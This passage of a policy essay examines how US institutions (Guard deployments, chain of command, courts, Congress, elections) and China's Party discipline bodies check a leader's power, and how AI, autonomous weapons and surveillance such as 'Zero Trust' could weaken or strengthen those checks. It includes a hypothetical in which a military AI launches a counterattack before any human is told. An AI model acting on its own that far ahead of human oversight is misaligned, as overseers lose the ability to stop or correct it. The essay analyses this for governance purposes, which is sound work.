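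The Guard left Los Angeles after that ruling. On 23 October 2026, the appeals court that had let the troops stay ruled that the president had probably acted illegally (Somin, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, 2026). It held that judges can review such decisions and owe the president only limited deference. It also rejected the claim of a rebellion as not even a plausible assessment "within a 'range of honest judgment'" (*Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal*, 2026). The panel was split (Law360, *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment*), and the government can seek further review.

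In Los Angeles, a judge took four days to rule against the president, and an appeals court took more than sixteen months to agree. The decisive difference from Chicago was whether troops could stay on the streets in the meantime, which matters because a president attempting a self-coup would need less time than that.

The deployment in Washington remains in dispute. The capital has no governor, and the president commands its Guard directly. A trial judge ruled against the deployment in November 2025, but an appeals court let it continue during the appeal. Judges questioned the government's lawyers at a hearing on 14 October 2026, according to Arab News' *Appeals court judges question the government about Trump’s DC National Guard deployment* (2026), and no decision had been reported by early December. Tennessee's governor agreed to a deployment in Memphis, so Trump did not need to take control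 of the state's Guard. A governor's consent removes most of the legal problems Trump faced in California and Illinois.

### Who can refuse an order

Suppose a president orders troops to clear protesters from around a state capitol so that its legislature cannot meet. The order would pass through several people:

1. Lawyers at the Justice Department and the White House advise on whether the order is legal. They can refuse to approve it, but the president can overrule or replace them.
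2. The defense secretary passes on the order. In June 2020 Mark Esper, who then held the post, said publicly that he opposed using the Insurrection Act against protests. Trump did not invoke it, and fired him five months later.
3. The general who leads Northern Command, which runs military operations in North America, turns the order into a plan. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, only gives advice and is not in the chain of command.
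4. Military lawyers advise commanders at each level on when their troops may use force. They can't veto an order, but a commander who ignores them has trouble claiming later that he didn't know it was illegal.
5. Unit commanders tell their soldiers what to do.
6. Soldiers carry out the order, refuse it, or find reasons to be slow.

The governor is outside this chain but controls the state's Guard and can refuse a request for troops, as governors could in Memphis. Once the president takes over the Guard, the governor can only sue.

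American soldiers must obey lawful orders and refuse plainly unlawful ones. Military courts presume that an order is lawful, so a soldier who refuses one risks conviction at a court-martial if the judge rules that it was lawful. But a soldier who commits a crime cannot use orders as a defence if he knew they were unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense would have known. In 1973 a military appeals court applied this rule to Lieutenant William Calley, who said he had been ordered to kill the villagers at My Lai.

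The duty to disobey unlawful orders works best against atrocities. Any soldier can see that an order to shoot unarmed people who threaten nobody is unlawful. An order to stand outside a capitol and let nobody in is much harder to judge, particularly if the president has declared an insurrection and a government lawyer has approved the order. Judges disagreed over whether the Los Angeles deployment was legal even after months of briefing, so a young soldier could not be expected to decide on the first morning. The duty is therefore a weak protection against the orders a careful president would be most likely to give. Senior officers and lawyers matter more in those cases because they have more time and information.

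Those people are also the easiest to replace. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want "roadblocks" to the president's orders. LawAI cites the politicisation of the military's legal corps as one reason it doubts the country is ready for AI in government. In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all with military or intelligence backgrounds, released a video reminding troops that they could refuse illegal orders. The Pentagon opened an investigation into one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain.

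### What drones would change

The pilot of a remotely operated drone can still refuse an order to fire. Refusing may even be easier for the pilot than for a soldier in the street, because a crowd can't hurt someone sitting in another state, so the pilot has no reason to fire out of fear. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets on its own once someone has activated it, so it needs no pilot. It could also replace the junior officers who would otherwise direct a squad, but the defense secretary, the lawyers and the general in charge would still see the order.

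Replacing only the lowest ranks with autonomous weapons would still help a president a great deal. He can dismiss a defense secretary in an afternoon and keep dismissing generals until one agrees, but he can't replace tens of thousands of soldiers, who learn what an order means only when they see the people in front of them. A person would have to activate the weapons and would have the same duty as a soldier to refuse a plainly unlawful order. But that person would have to decide earlier, before anybody knew who was in the crowd or what they were doing.

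AI could also replace people behind the front line. Rozenshtein says that Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing video with AI, lets 20 people do what once took 2,000. If the military used the smaller team to watch an American city unlawfully, there would be 1,980 fewer people who might notice and tell a journalist. This kind of replacement is already practical. In June 2025 the border agency flew large surveillance drones over the Los Angeles protests, so even unarmed drones have a role in such operations.

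The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons permits them but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That may mean approving each shot or only deciding where and when to switch the weapon on. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive relies heavily on the laws of war, which were not designed for policing protests.

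Separate Pentagon guidance from 2015 allowed armed drones inside the United States only for training, exercises and tests. That guidance addresses the danger discussed here much more directly, but a defense secretary can withdraw it. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to the autonomous-weapons directive, which would warn legislators of a change but not give them the power to veto it. LawAI treats the rules for using military AI domestically as an open question for researchers and legislators, including whether the systems should have built-in legal limits that commanders cannot easily override.

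The military is reorganising its drone forces. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would put scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer and have some of the powers of a military service, such as buying equipment.

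The command's purpose is to fight foreign enemies with cheap drones, and the mission statement Vincent quotes includes nothing about domestic operations. The risk is that a single headquarters would set common standards and buy common software. Davidson sees variety among military systems as an obstacle to controlling an automated military, and this would reduce that variety. It would also put one general, whom the president can remove, in charge of much of the force.

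For now, the limits of drones offer real protection. Drones can watch a crowd, frighten it or kill people in it, but they can't check identity papers, search an office or take a legislator into custody. They run out of power, struggle in bad weather and lose contact when someone jams their signals. In Ukraine, where drones have caused a large share of the casualties, both armies have still needed infantry to hold ground. Drones also need people to maintain, arm and launch them. A president who sent only drones to a state capitol could kill the people there more easily than remove them, and an order to kill them is the kind that operators are most likely to recognise as unlawful. Over the next few years, AI therefore looks more likely to reduce the number of soldiers and analysts in a domestic deployment than to replace them all.

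Congress still has a chance to set terms, because creating a combatant command of this kind requires a statute. That statute could prohibit armed autonomous systems in domestic law enforcement and require a named officer to approve any other use inside the country. The memo directs officials to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December 2026. It adds that if no legislation is forthcoming, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

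## Courts, Congress and elections as limits on a president

Judges, members of Congress and county election officials do not work for the president, who cannot fire them or replace them with software. But they can check only what they know about, and they usually act after the executive does. AI could make both problems worse, because it lets executive officials act faster and can hide their reasons.

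### Courts

A judge who thinks a federal policy is probably illegal can issue an injunction, an order that stops officials from carrying it out. Judges used to block some policies for everyone in the country. In June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. CASA* that Congress had probably never given judges this power. An injunction may now go only as far as needed to give complete relief to the people who sued.

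The case concerned President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States to parents who were there unlawfully or temporarily. If one family sued, a judge could protect that family's child, but officials could apply the order to other children until their parents sued too. AI would increase this imbalance, because an agency can run the same program on a million people, each of whom needs a lawyer to challenge the result.

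Courts still have other ways to protect everyone. Sohoni's *In CASA You Missed It* (2026) points out that judges can throw out a whole rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, protect a large group through a class action, or grant broad relief to states and associations that sue. She adds that the administration has consistently exaggerated what the Court decided.

Opponents of the citizenship order turned to class actions. Within two weeks a judge in New Hampshire blocked the order for affected children nationwide, and a year later the Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional, as Bomboy explains in *The Supreme Court in Review* (2026). Judges can also protect a whole class temporarily before they formally approve it. Harvard Law School's William Rubenstein calls this "an enormous assistance" to people challenging the administration, because they can get help sooner.

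The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) counted 34 nationwide injunctions in the five months before the ruling. A year after the ruling, 14 of them were still in force and judges had issued 16 more. The count leaves out most class actions, so it understates how often courts still block a policy for everyone.

An injunction works only if officials obey it. The Associated Press reviewed the administration's first 15 months and found that trial judges had ruled that it violated an order in at least 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of the lawsuits in which courts had blocked its actions. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Routinely Violate Court Orders* (2026) quotes the review, which also found more than 250 lapses in individual immigration cases. Higher courts sided with the White House in nearly half of the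 31 lawsuits, according to Fortune (2026), and the White House says it complies with lawful rulings. But a later win on appeal doesn't excuse earlier disobedience, because officials must follow an order until a higher court lifts it.

In January 2026 Judge Patrick Schiltz of Minnesota listed at least 96 orders in 74 cases that the government had violated since the start of the month, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. He had summoned the head of ICE to appear in person, but cancelled the hearing once the agency released the detainee in that case. He wrote that ICE had probably broken more orders that month than "some federal agencies have violated in their entire existence", as quoted by Just Security.

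Schiltz got results by threatening to question one senior official. Judges can also fine or jail people for contempt, but they rely on marshals who answer to the executive, and a president can pardon criminal contempt. Truthout reported in 2025 that no judge whose orders officials had ignored had yet tried punitive measures. Some of the immigration lapses may have happened because an overloaded agency lost track of deadlines. AI could track every deadline, so an agency that used it would find it harder to blame confusion.

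Criminal law restrains a president less than it used to. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that prosecutors cannot charge a former president for using powers that belong to the president alone, such as pardoning people or directing the Justice Department. For other official acts, prosecutors must first show that a prosecution would pose no danger of intruding on the executive branch. A president has no immunity for unofficial acts, but judges may not consider motive when they decide which acts are official. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that a president who ordered Navy commandos to kill a rival would be immune. Chief Justice Roberts dismissed this as "fear mongering", but he did not say whether the president in her example would be immune.

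The immunity covers only the president. Courts can still block an illegal order, Congress can still impeach the president for giving it, and the officials who carry it out can still go to prison. A president can pardon those officials for federal crimes but not for state ones. Criminal law now limits a sitting president mainly through these officials' fear of prosecution, and that limit disappears wherever an AI agent does the work instead. Prosecutors could charge whoever set the agent up, but that person might truthfully say that nobody told them what it was for. LawAI asks whether Congress should let people sue the government for damages when its AI violates their rights. Taxpayers would pay those damages, so the lawsuits would compensate victims but would not deter a president the way prison deters an official.

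### The double black box and the speed problem

Judges are most reluctant to question a president's claims about national security. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians who died in a bomber crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force said that releasing it would expose military secrets, and the Supreme Court let it withhold the report without any judge reading it. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and gave no technical details of the secret equipment on board.

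Deeks calls the use of AI under official secrecy a "double black box". The inner box is the AI system, and the outer box is the secrecy, including the state secrets privilege that grew out of *Reynolds*. A judge who gets past the secrecy may find only a model's score, where officials would once have written a memo giving their reasons. The outside experts who could best study the model have no clearance to see it.

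Investigators can test an AI system even if nobody can explain how it works, so a lack of explanation is a less serious obstacle than a lack of access. They could run the same model on a person's file twice, changing only the person's party membership, and see whether the score changed. No one can repeat an official's decision like that. But investigators need the model and its records to run such a test, so Congress would gain most by securing access to them.

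AI can also finish a job before anybody outside hears of it. Rozenshtein imagines a night on which this happens:

- At 3:47 a.m. a foreign military's AI probes the control systems of the East Coast power grid. US Cyber Command's AI detects it in 30 milliseconds and within about a second chooses to counterattack, using authority that officials delegated in advance.
- By 3:50 it has knocked out foreign air defences and destabilised the attacker's own power grid.
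- At 3:51 an officer receives notice of the completed operation.
- At 7:30 the president hears about it over breakfast.
- Later that day, congressional leaders learn of it from CNN.

Existing law gives the Pentagon 48 hours to notify the congressional defence committees of a sensitive cyber operation, so it could comply and still tell them too late to stop it. A judge would probably never hear a challenge to the operation, because nobody in a position to sue would know enough about it to do so.

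The president in this story has lost control along with everyone else, so the story illustrates failed oversight better than a seizure of power. In a domestic version, the president would choose when to act. For example, an AI system could freeze the accounts of 500 voter-registration groups on the Friday before an election, and even a judge who acted as fast as the one who blocked the Chicago deployment within five days would be too late.

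The speed of such a system is a smaller problem than it seems, because people first have to write the rules it follows, which takes weeks or months. Congress could demand to see those rules before anyone uses them. It could also require a delay for actions that aren't urgent, such as a three-day wait before an agency cancels 10,000 grants, while exempting actions that can't wait for a judge, such as missile defence.

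### Congress

The government may spend only what Congress has appropriated. Control over spending is Congress's strongest power because Congress can refuse money without the president's signature. Much of the government's funding runs out each year if Congress does nothing.

Refusing to fund a president works less well when Congress has already granted the money. A 2025 law gave ICE about $75 billion to spend over roughly four years, so withholding next year's budget would not quickly stop it. A president can also decline to spend money that Congress has granted. In August 2025 the administration asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the financial year that the money would expire before Congress had to answer, which is known as a pocket rescission. The Supreme Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion while a lawsuit continued. AI could further weaken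 Congress's control over funding by making government cheaper to run. An agency that needed a tenth of its present staff could operate much longer on fees and old appropriations.

Congress can also demand documents and testimony by subpoena. It can refer people who refuse to the Justice Department for prosecution, but the department answers to the president. It can also sue them, which takes time. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office. If an AI model made the decision under investigation, the official who testifies may not know why the model made it. The committee would need the model's instructions, its logs and a copy of the exact version the agency used.

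Inspectors general can get such records without a lawsuit, because they work inside the agencies. They investigate waste and abuse and report to both the agency's head and Congress. A president who removes one must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, which Trump did not do when he fired seventeen in January 2025. Eight sued, and a judge agreed that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate them, because the president could give notice and fire them again. Carrier and Carothers write that loyalists replaced the inspectors Trump fired. An inspector general who owes the job to the president can still read an AI system's logs, but has less reason to publish what they contain. Trump also fired the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers.

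Impeachment depends on votes and is the limit that AI changes least. In 2021, 57 senators voted to convict Trump over the attack on the Capitol, ten short of the number required. The Senate has never removed a president. National Journal's *Democrats lay groundwork for a firehose of legislative and investigative efforts* (2026) predicts that the next Congress will impeach Cabinet members, but removing them also takes two-thirds of the Senate. After the November election, Trump ordered a Justice Department probe "on impeachment threats", according to a headline in CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates* (2026). The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say and how they vote in Congress, but an investigation may still intimidate some of them.

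The veto is the main reason Congress rarely takes power back from a president. When the new Congress meets in January, Democrats will be about 30 votes short of overriding a veto in the House and 11 short in the Senate, if everyone votes. Most bills also need 60 senators to end debate, and Democrats will have 56, including the two independents who sit with them. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans* (2026) therefore predicts many investigations and little major legislation.

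Congress does override vetoes when members of both parties badly want a bill. It passed limits on the president's war powers over Nixon's veto in 1973 and the annual defence bill over Trump's on 1 January 2021. Limits on executive-branch AI would have the best chance of becoming law as part of a bill with that kind of support.

### Elections and the states

The Constitution lets the states set the rules for congressional elections, lets Congress override those rules, and gives the president no role. Officials in roughly 10,000 counties, cities and towns register voters and count ballots, and none of them reports to the federal government. In March 2025 Trump ordered changes anyway, including proof of citizenship to register, but courts blocked that requirement. In *Watson v. Republican National Committee* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that states may count ballots mailed by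 election day that arrive up to five days later.

By August 2025 the Justice Department had also demanded voter lists and other election records from at least fifteen states, according to Carrier and Carothers. Some states refused, and the department sued them. A federal judge dismissed its case against California in January 2026.

AI makes these lists more useful to a president, because software can compare them with the citizenship records in SAVE and many other records. In a state with six million registered voters, software that wrongly flagged one in every 500 as a noncitizen would put 12,000 citizens under suspicion. If a quarter of them missed the letter asking for proof, 3,000 would lose their registrations, enough to decide a very close race. Software could also produce thousands of individual challenges that a small county office would have to answer by hand. But federal officials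 can't remove anyone from the rolls themselves. They need state and local officials to do it, and they can't replace those officials with AI.

The midterms of 3 November 2026 tested these arrangements. Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the first nationwide vote of Trump's second term, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). By early December they had at least 260 of the 435 House seats and 54 in the Senate. They led the national House vote by about 14 percentage points.

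This is strong evidence that American voters can still defeat a president's party. It is weaker evidence that they could do so in a close election, because no plausible interference with voter rolls could have overcome a lead of 14 points. The result also leaves the president in office until January 2029. Elections also depend on a few individuals doing their duty, as Vice President Mike Pence did in January 2021 when he refused to reject electoral votes. A 2022 law made clear that the vice president has no power to reject them.

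### How far the checks have weakened

Carrier and Carothers, who also cover Brazil, Ecuador, El Salvador and Poland, compare what leaders targeted, how fast they moved and how much damage they did.

Trump concentrated unusually hard on the executive branch. Viktor Orbán's party won 68 percent of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, so he already controlled his government and could rewrite the constitution. Trump had narrow majorities in Congress and a constitution that is very hard to amend, and he relied on orders, dismissals and funding threats. He attacked judges' legitimacy but left the structure of the courts alone. By contrast, Poland's ruling party lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges to make room for loyalists, and El Salvador's legislature removed every judge on the constitutional court. Trump used federal money to put pressure on universities and charities,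 as when the government froze Harvard's funds.

Carrier and Carothers found that Donald Trump, in his second term, did in weeks what took even the fastest of the other leaders they studied months. In his first days back in office, he took steps to control the civil service that unfolded over about a year in Hungary. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan governed Turkey for several years before his attacks on its institutions became intense.

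The damage looked milder to them mainly because Trump had not written his gains into law. They were comparing seven months with cases that lasted up to two decades, and parts of their judgment are now out of date. *Trump v. Slaughter* has since given his control of the executive branch a constitutional basis that a later Congress cannot repeal. Bomboy reports that the Court also ruled in 2026 that judges may hear only constitutional challenges to the government's decision to end protection for Haitian and Syrian immigrants. Judges' trust in the government has also suffered. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* counts 90 cases in which courts distrusted the government's information or assurances. According to a University of Wisconsin–Madison summary, former judges said that earlier administrations seldom disobeyed court orders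 and generally apologised when they did.

But the president has also suffered several defeats. Courts ended the emergency tariffs and kept the National Guard out of Chicago, and the citizenship order never took effect. In November 2025 the Republican-controlled Congress, with a House vote of 427 to 1, forced the release of government files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which Trump had resisted for months. A month later the Indiana Senate, which Republicans also control, rejected a congressional map he had demanded, although Texas had adopted one to gain the party up to five seats.

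These defeats make it hard to argue that the checks have already failed. Checks inside the executive branch have weakened most, but judges, voters and some state politicians still stop the president on large public questions. The checks look weakest when the government deals with many little-known people, such as immigration detainees, which is also the sort of work that automation suits best. Each violation in these cases is small, and a court has to find it separately.

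### Proposed remedies

Rozenshtein suggests requiring Congress to authorise powerful AI systems before the executive uses them, and LawAI asks whether each system and each function should need separate approval. A president would veto a broad requirement, so Congress would probably have to attach it to spending bills. Congress would also have to decide what counts as a new system, since suppliers may update a model every few weeks. Approving functions, such as selecting people for arrest, would be more practical than approving every version of a model.

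Besides AI that automatically reports to Congress, LawAI asks about AI that automatically obeys court orders. Such a system would need to know which orders are in force, which is difficult because an appeals court may suspend a ruling within hours. The main obstacle to both ideas is that the executive runs the system and can alter or replace it. Sending a live copy of the system's records to a court or the Government Accountability Office would at least make tampering visible. For classified work, LawAI raises the possibility of a separate AI auditor that could check a system without revealing its secrets.

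A law could make emergencies expire after 30 or 60 days unless Congress renewed them. Congress could then end an emergency by doing nothing, and the president could no longer use a veto to keep it in force. This is the most useful of the proposals because it needs no new technology and fixes a known flaw. A president would have to sign the law or have a veto overridden, so it is most likely to pass under a president who campaigned on it or is too weak to resist. Congress might renew emergencies out of habit, but its members would at least have to vote.

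Better AI tools could help judges and legislators keep up with the executive branch. A committee could use them to search a million pages of agency records, and a court could use them to test the government's technical claims. LawAI points out that courts often defer to the executive because it has more expertise, so equal expertise would weaken the case for deference. But in 2025 two federal judges withdrew error-filled rulings that their staff had drafted with AI. Better understanding may also not be enough, according to Rozenshtein, because legislators and judges may understand a system and still choose to defer. Congress had the Government Accountability Office's findings on illegally withheld funds in 2025, for example, but its majority did little about them.

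## China's leader and the Party's own limits on him

An American president who wants more power has to get past judges, legislators and voters. The people who could stop a Chinese general secretary all belong to the Party he leads, and most of them owe him their posts. He has more trouble with lower-ranking officials, because he governs through tens of millions of them and they decide how much to tell him. AI could help him watch both groups, though several local governments have switched off a system that monitored their own staff.

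### Who could remove a general secretary

The Central Committee elects the General Secretary, so it is the obvious body to replace him. The Party charter lets the committee strip one of its own members of Party posts, or expel him, by a two-thirds vote at a plenum (a full meeting), though it has no procedure for a vote of no confidence. Removing him this way would have taken 108 votes at the October 2026 plenum, which 162 full members attended.

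Calling such a vote would be difficult because the Politburo convenes the Central Committee, and the General Secretary convenes the Politburo. His opponents would also have to find one another first. *Terminal Authority* (Ajirotutu, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Party requires officials to record and report their meetings, so leaders who met informally would arouse suspicions of factionalism. Singh's coordination problem also applies here. A member might vote against the leader if enough others would, but has no safe way to ask them.

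The Party has removed general secretaries before. Deng Xiaoping forced out Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989, but Deng held the real power while both men held the title. Ajirotutu and colleagues note that the Party has never permanently brought down a supreme leader. Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen heir, comes closest to being an exception. The Politburo pressed him to give up the chairmanship in late 1980, and the Central Committee replaced him the following June. Hua had led the Party for less than five years, and Deng already had more support. All three men lost their posts when someone else had more authority, and Ajirotutu and colleagues find nobody today whose status comes close to Xi Jinping's.

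Retired leaders used to supply that authority. Deng had the backing of other veterans when he removed Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang, and later leaders consulted their predecessors about top appointments. Xi skipped these consultations when he chose the new Politburo in 2022, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Xi Jinping’s end to China’s collective leadership model*. At the close of that year's congress, attendants led Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, out of the hall in front of the cameras. State media said he felt unwell. Some observers thought Xi had humiliated him on purpose, but there is no conclusive public evidence either way.

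At the same congress, four of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, including the premier, Li Keqiang, lost their seats on the Central Committee, as PBS's *China reaffirms President Xi Jinping’s dominance, removes Premier Li Keqiang* reported. Brødsgaard's *The 20th Congress of the CCP* describes the new Standing Committee as made up of Xi's close associates.

Xi's colleagues have also lost some informal protections. According to the China Leadership Monitor, the Party had gradually developed norms on retirement and succession, and a tacit agreement not to pursue its highest officials for corruption. None of these norms remains fully intact. This makes it much riskier for Politburo members to disagree with the leader, even occasionally, because they could face an investigation instead of a quiet retirement.

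The Central Committee has shrunk since the congress elected its 205 full members in 2022. Total attendance at the October 2026 plenum was the lowest in decades, according to *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026). The meeting confirmed 33 expulsions that the leadership had already decided, including that of Ma Xingrui, a former Politburo member. Chen Gang of the National University of Singapore told Loo that the Party had expelled about a fifth of the committee's full members. Those members won their seats ten years into Xi's anti-corruption campaign, so he is now removing people from a committee he had already shaped.

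Xi also controls what the committee discusses. In January 2026 he proposed the plenum's topic, Party discipline, and then headed the group that drafted its resolution, according to the official account *新征程上强党强国的光辉文献* (张, 丁 and 孙, 2026). In the resolution, adopted on 29 October, the Central Committee (中共中央) tells members to uphold Xi's position as the Party's core and repeats the old principle that all members obey the national congress and the Central Committee. The committee therefore keeps formal authority over him, and a majority against him could cite that principle if one ever managed to form.

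### The discipline commission

The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection investigates Party members. Since 2018 it has also been able to investigate public employees outside the Party through a partner body, the National Supervisory Commission. The discipline commission and the Organization Department, which handles senior appointments, keep files on officials. An agency with these powers could in principle be the most serious check on a general secretary, because it could find evidence against him.

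In practice, the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI) works for Xi Jinping. Its head, Li Xi, sits on the Politburo Standing Committee that Xi Jinping assembled in 2022. In January 2026, the CCDI promised to eliminate "two-faced people" and to protect the authority of the Central Committee "with Comrade Xi Jinping at its core", as translated in *What the CCDI Plenary Tells us about China's Anti-Corruption & Discipline Inspection Agenda* from Tracking People's Daily. Xi Jinping has promoted one of the CCDI's deputy heads, Zhang Shengmin, to vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission.

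The commission opened cases against 181 centrally managed officials in 2025 (Yang, 2026, *China's anti-graft authorities reveal extent of year's work*). There are roughly 3,000 such officials, according to Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026), so about one in seventeen came under investigation that year. Many were probably corrupt, but a leader who chooses which cases go ahead can still use them to remove rivals.

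### Why the legislature and courts offer little help

Chinese law gives no outside body the power to overrule the Party. In 2017 the Party wrote into its charter that it "leads everything", including the government, the army and the schools. In 2022 it amended the charter to call itself the highest force for political leadership, according to CCAS's comparison of the two versions.

The Party's leaders choose who will run the National People's Congress and which major laws it will consider. The full congress normally meets for only a week or two each year, and its standing committee does most of the legislative work. The committee has occasionally delayed a technical measure. In April 1999, a bill to introduce a fuel tax fell one vote short, and the committee didn't pass it until six months later. But legislators have never used their votes to remove a Party leader.

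Judges are weaker still. The constitution gives the legislature's standing committee the power to interpret it, so no court can strike down a national law. Legislatures appoint and dismiss judges, and Party committees supervise the courts. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then China's chief justice, told judges to reject judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. In December 2025 the Politburo reviewed new regulations on the Party's leadership of the legal system, according to 前沿交叉科学院党委's *2025年12月组织生活学习材料汇编* (2025), a study pack for Party members at a Beijing university.

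Citizens can sue government agencies and sometimes win. These lawsuits help the leadership learn about abuses by local officials, but they do not limit the leadership itself.

### What officials hide from the leader

In 2016 the Chinese government had more than 50 million people on its payroll, according to state media. Xi depends on them to carry out his policies and to report honestly on the results. Anthony Saich of Harvard told Loo that Xi may control the political centre but remains frustrated with local officials, who "often feign compliance or remain passive". Chinese people call this passivity "lying flat".

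Stricter discipline can make this worse. Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt of the University of Zurich told Loo that officials face punishment both for mistakes and for doing nothing. They protect themselves by documenting everything, chasing rankings and reporting the numbers their superiors want. Christopher Carothers notes that revised Party rules make officials more accountable for their subordinates' offences. This gives officials a reason to supervise more closely, but also to hide any offences they find.

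A report from a township passes through the county, the prefecture and the province before it reaches Beijing. If officials at each of these four levels leave out a fifth of the bad news, about 41 percent of it will arrive (0.8^4). Independent journalists could publish some of the rest, but they face growing restrictions. In February 2026 the authorities detained journalists who had just published a corruption exposé about a county Party secretary, according to CECC's *China Monitor #3*.

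### How AI could ease the problem

AI could let the central leadership examine records without waiting for each level of government to pass them up. The simplest use is to compare what officials declare with what they own. Senior officials must report their property and their relatives' businesses to the Party, but staff have had time to verify only a sample of these reports. Software could check every report against bank, land, vehicle and company records, then search the same records for the official's relatives and friends.

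Monitoring communications would matter more to a leader who feared his colleagues. Inspectors already read messages once they suspect someone. In 2018 a local discipline office in Anhui province said it had recovered a suspect's deleted WeChat conversations. A language model could read everybody's messages and flag, for instance, that two provincial leaders with no shared business had begun to talk every week. There is no published evidence that the Party does this to senior officials. But officials would have to talk to each other before trying to remove a general secretary, and they might not risk it if they believed AI was monitoring them.

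AI could also help the leader follow an order after he has given it. Suppose Beijing tells every province to close its illegal coal mines:

1. A model drafts the directive and turns it into separate tasks, each with a deadline and a responsible official.
2. Provinces report how many mines they have closed.
3. The system compares these reports with electricity use, rail freight and satellite images.
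4. It sends inspectors to the counties where coal is still moving.

The October resolution calls for closer tracking of how officials carry out central decisions, and for evaluation of the results. Fully automated tracking would need data that local officials could not alter, but they enter much of it themselves.

AI could also help the Party decide whom to promote. The resolution tells personnel departments to share information with discipline inspectors, auditors and the offices that receive public complaints, so that together they can judge candidates' loyalty and honesty. That passage does not mention AI, but AI is suited to combining their files on thousands of candidates. A loyalty score would be much less reliable than an asset check, because officials would soon learn what kind of speech or study record scored well, and the "two-faced" ones would probably learn fastest.

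### "Zero Trust"

The best-documented attempt to automate this kind of work is a system its researchers called "Zero Trust". The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had built it with the Party's discipline bodies (Chen, *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*). The system could search more than 150 protected central and local government databases. It used them to map each official's relationships and look for unusual events, such as a jump in savings, a new car, or a relative's bid for a government contract. It then estimated the chance that the event involved corruption and sent an alert if the result passed a set threshold.

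The researchers found it particularly useful for property transfers, construction, land purchases and demolitions. It could compare one source with another, which made false entries easier to spot. It could also use satellite images to check whether a funded village road had been built. Discipline officials spent many hours labelling suspicious patterns by hand to train it.

Since 2012 the system had caught 8,721 officials. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. Over the same period the Party and the state disciplined more than 1.4 million people, so the system accounted for about 0.6 percent of them. It ran in only 30 counties and cities, about 1 percent of the country, most of them poor and remote. The figures therefore don't show whether it found more corruption than human inspectors would have in the same places. Chen gives no count of false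 alarms either. One researcher said the system was right in most cases but bad at explaining how it reached its conclusions.

By 2019 Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan province, had switched the system off. None explained why, but one researcher suggested they "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". A discipline official in Xiushui county said no government officials there wanted to hand over their data, though they usually gave in to "a bit of pressure". Some officials pointed out that no law or regulation allowed a computer to search sensitive databases. An official in Ningxiang, where the system was still running, spoke of "enormous pressure".

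The designers chose places far from the centres of power to avoid provoking large-scale resistance, especially from the most powerful officials. Most of Chen's sources were anonymous, and their account of local motives is partly guesswork. But local governments could clearly stop a system meant to watch them. A leader who wanted to prevent this would have to run the system from Beijing and take the data whether or not local officials agreed.

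### Discipline inspection in 2025 and 2026

The Party has since made digital inspection a national policy. In January 2026 the discipline commission promised to speed up work on a "digital discipline inspection and supervision system". *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026) reports that inspection bodies are building data centres and platforms that supervise how officials use their powers.

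The published cases are mostly about money. RSIS's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* reports that in March 2025 inspectors in Suihua, a city in the north-east, used a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to examine old-age subsidies. They found payments still going to three dead people and a group of colluding officials behind the payments. RSIS also reports that in another case DeepSeek traced bribes through 20 shell companies in 72 hours, and that this would have taken three months by hand, but it does not say who measured this.

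In Zhejiang province, a system that analyses public bidding flagged several projects, and in January 2025 inspectors detained Feng Jiang, who managed state-owned assets. He had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to bribe the people judging their bids, according to NDTV's *China Enlists AI To Sniff Out Corruption In Public Bidding*. The government has since issued guidelines on using AI in public bidding.

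Data analysis has helped in at least one bigger case. Li Yong, a former general manager of the state oil company CNOOC, had moved more than 83 percent of his illicit gains abroad. Investigators compared decades of his work records with project documents and business contacts, and in August 2025 a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. But he was already under investigation when they did this, so it is evidence that software can help build a case, not that it can identify a senior official nobody suspected.

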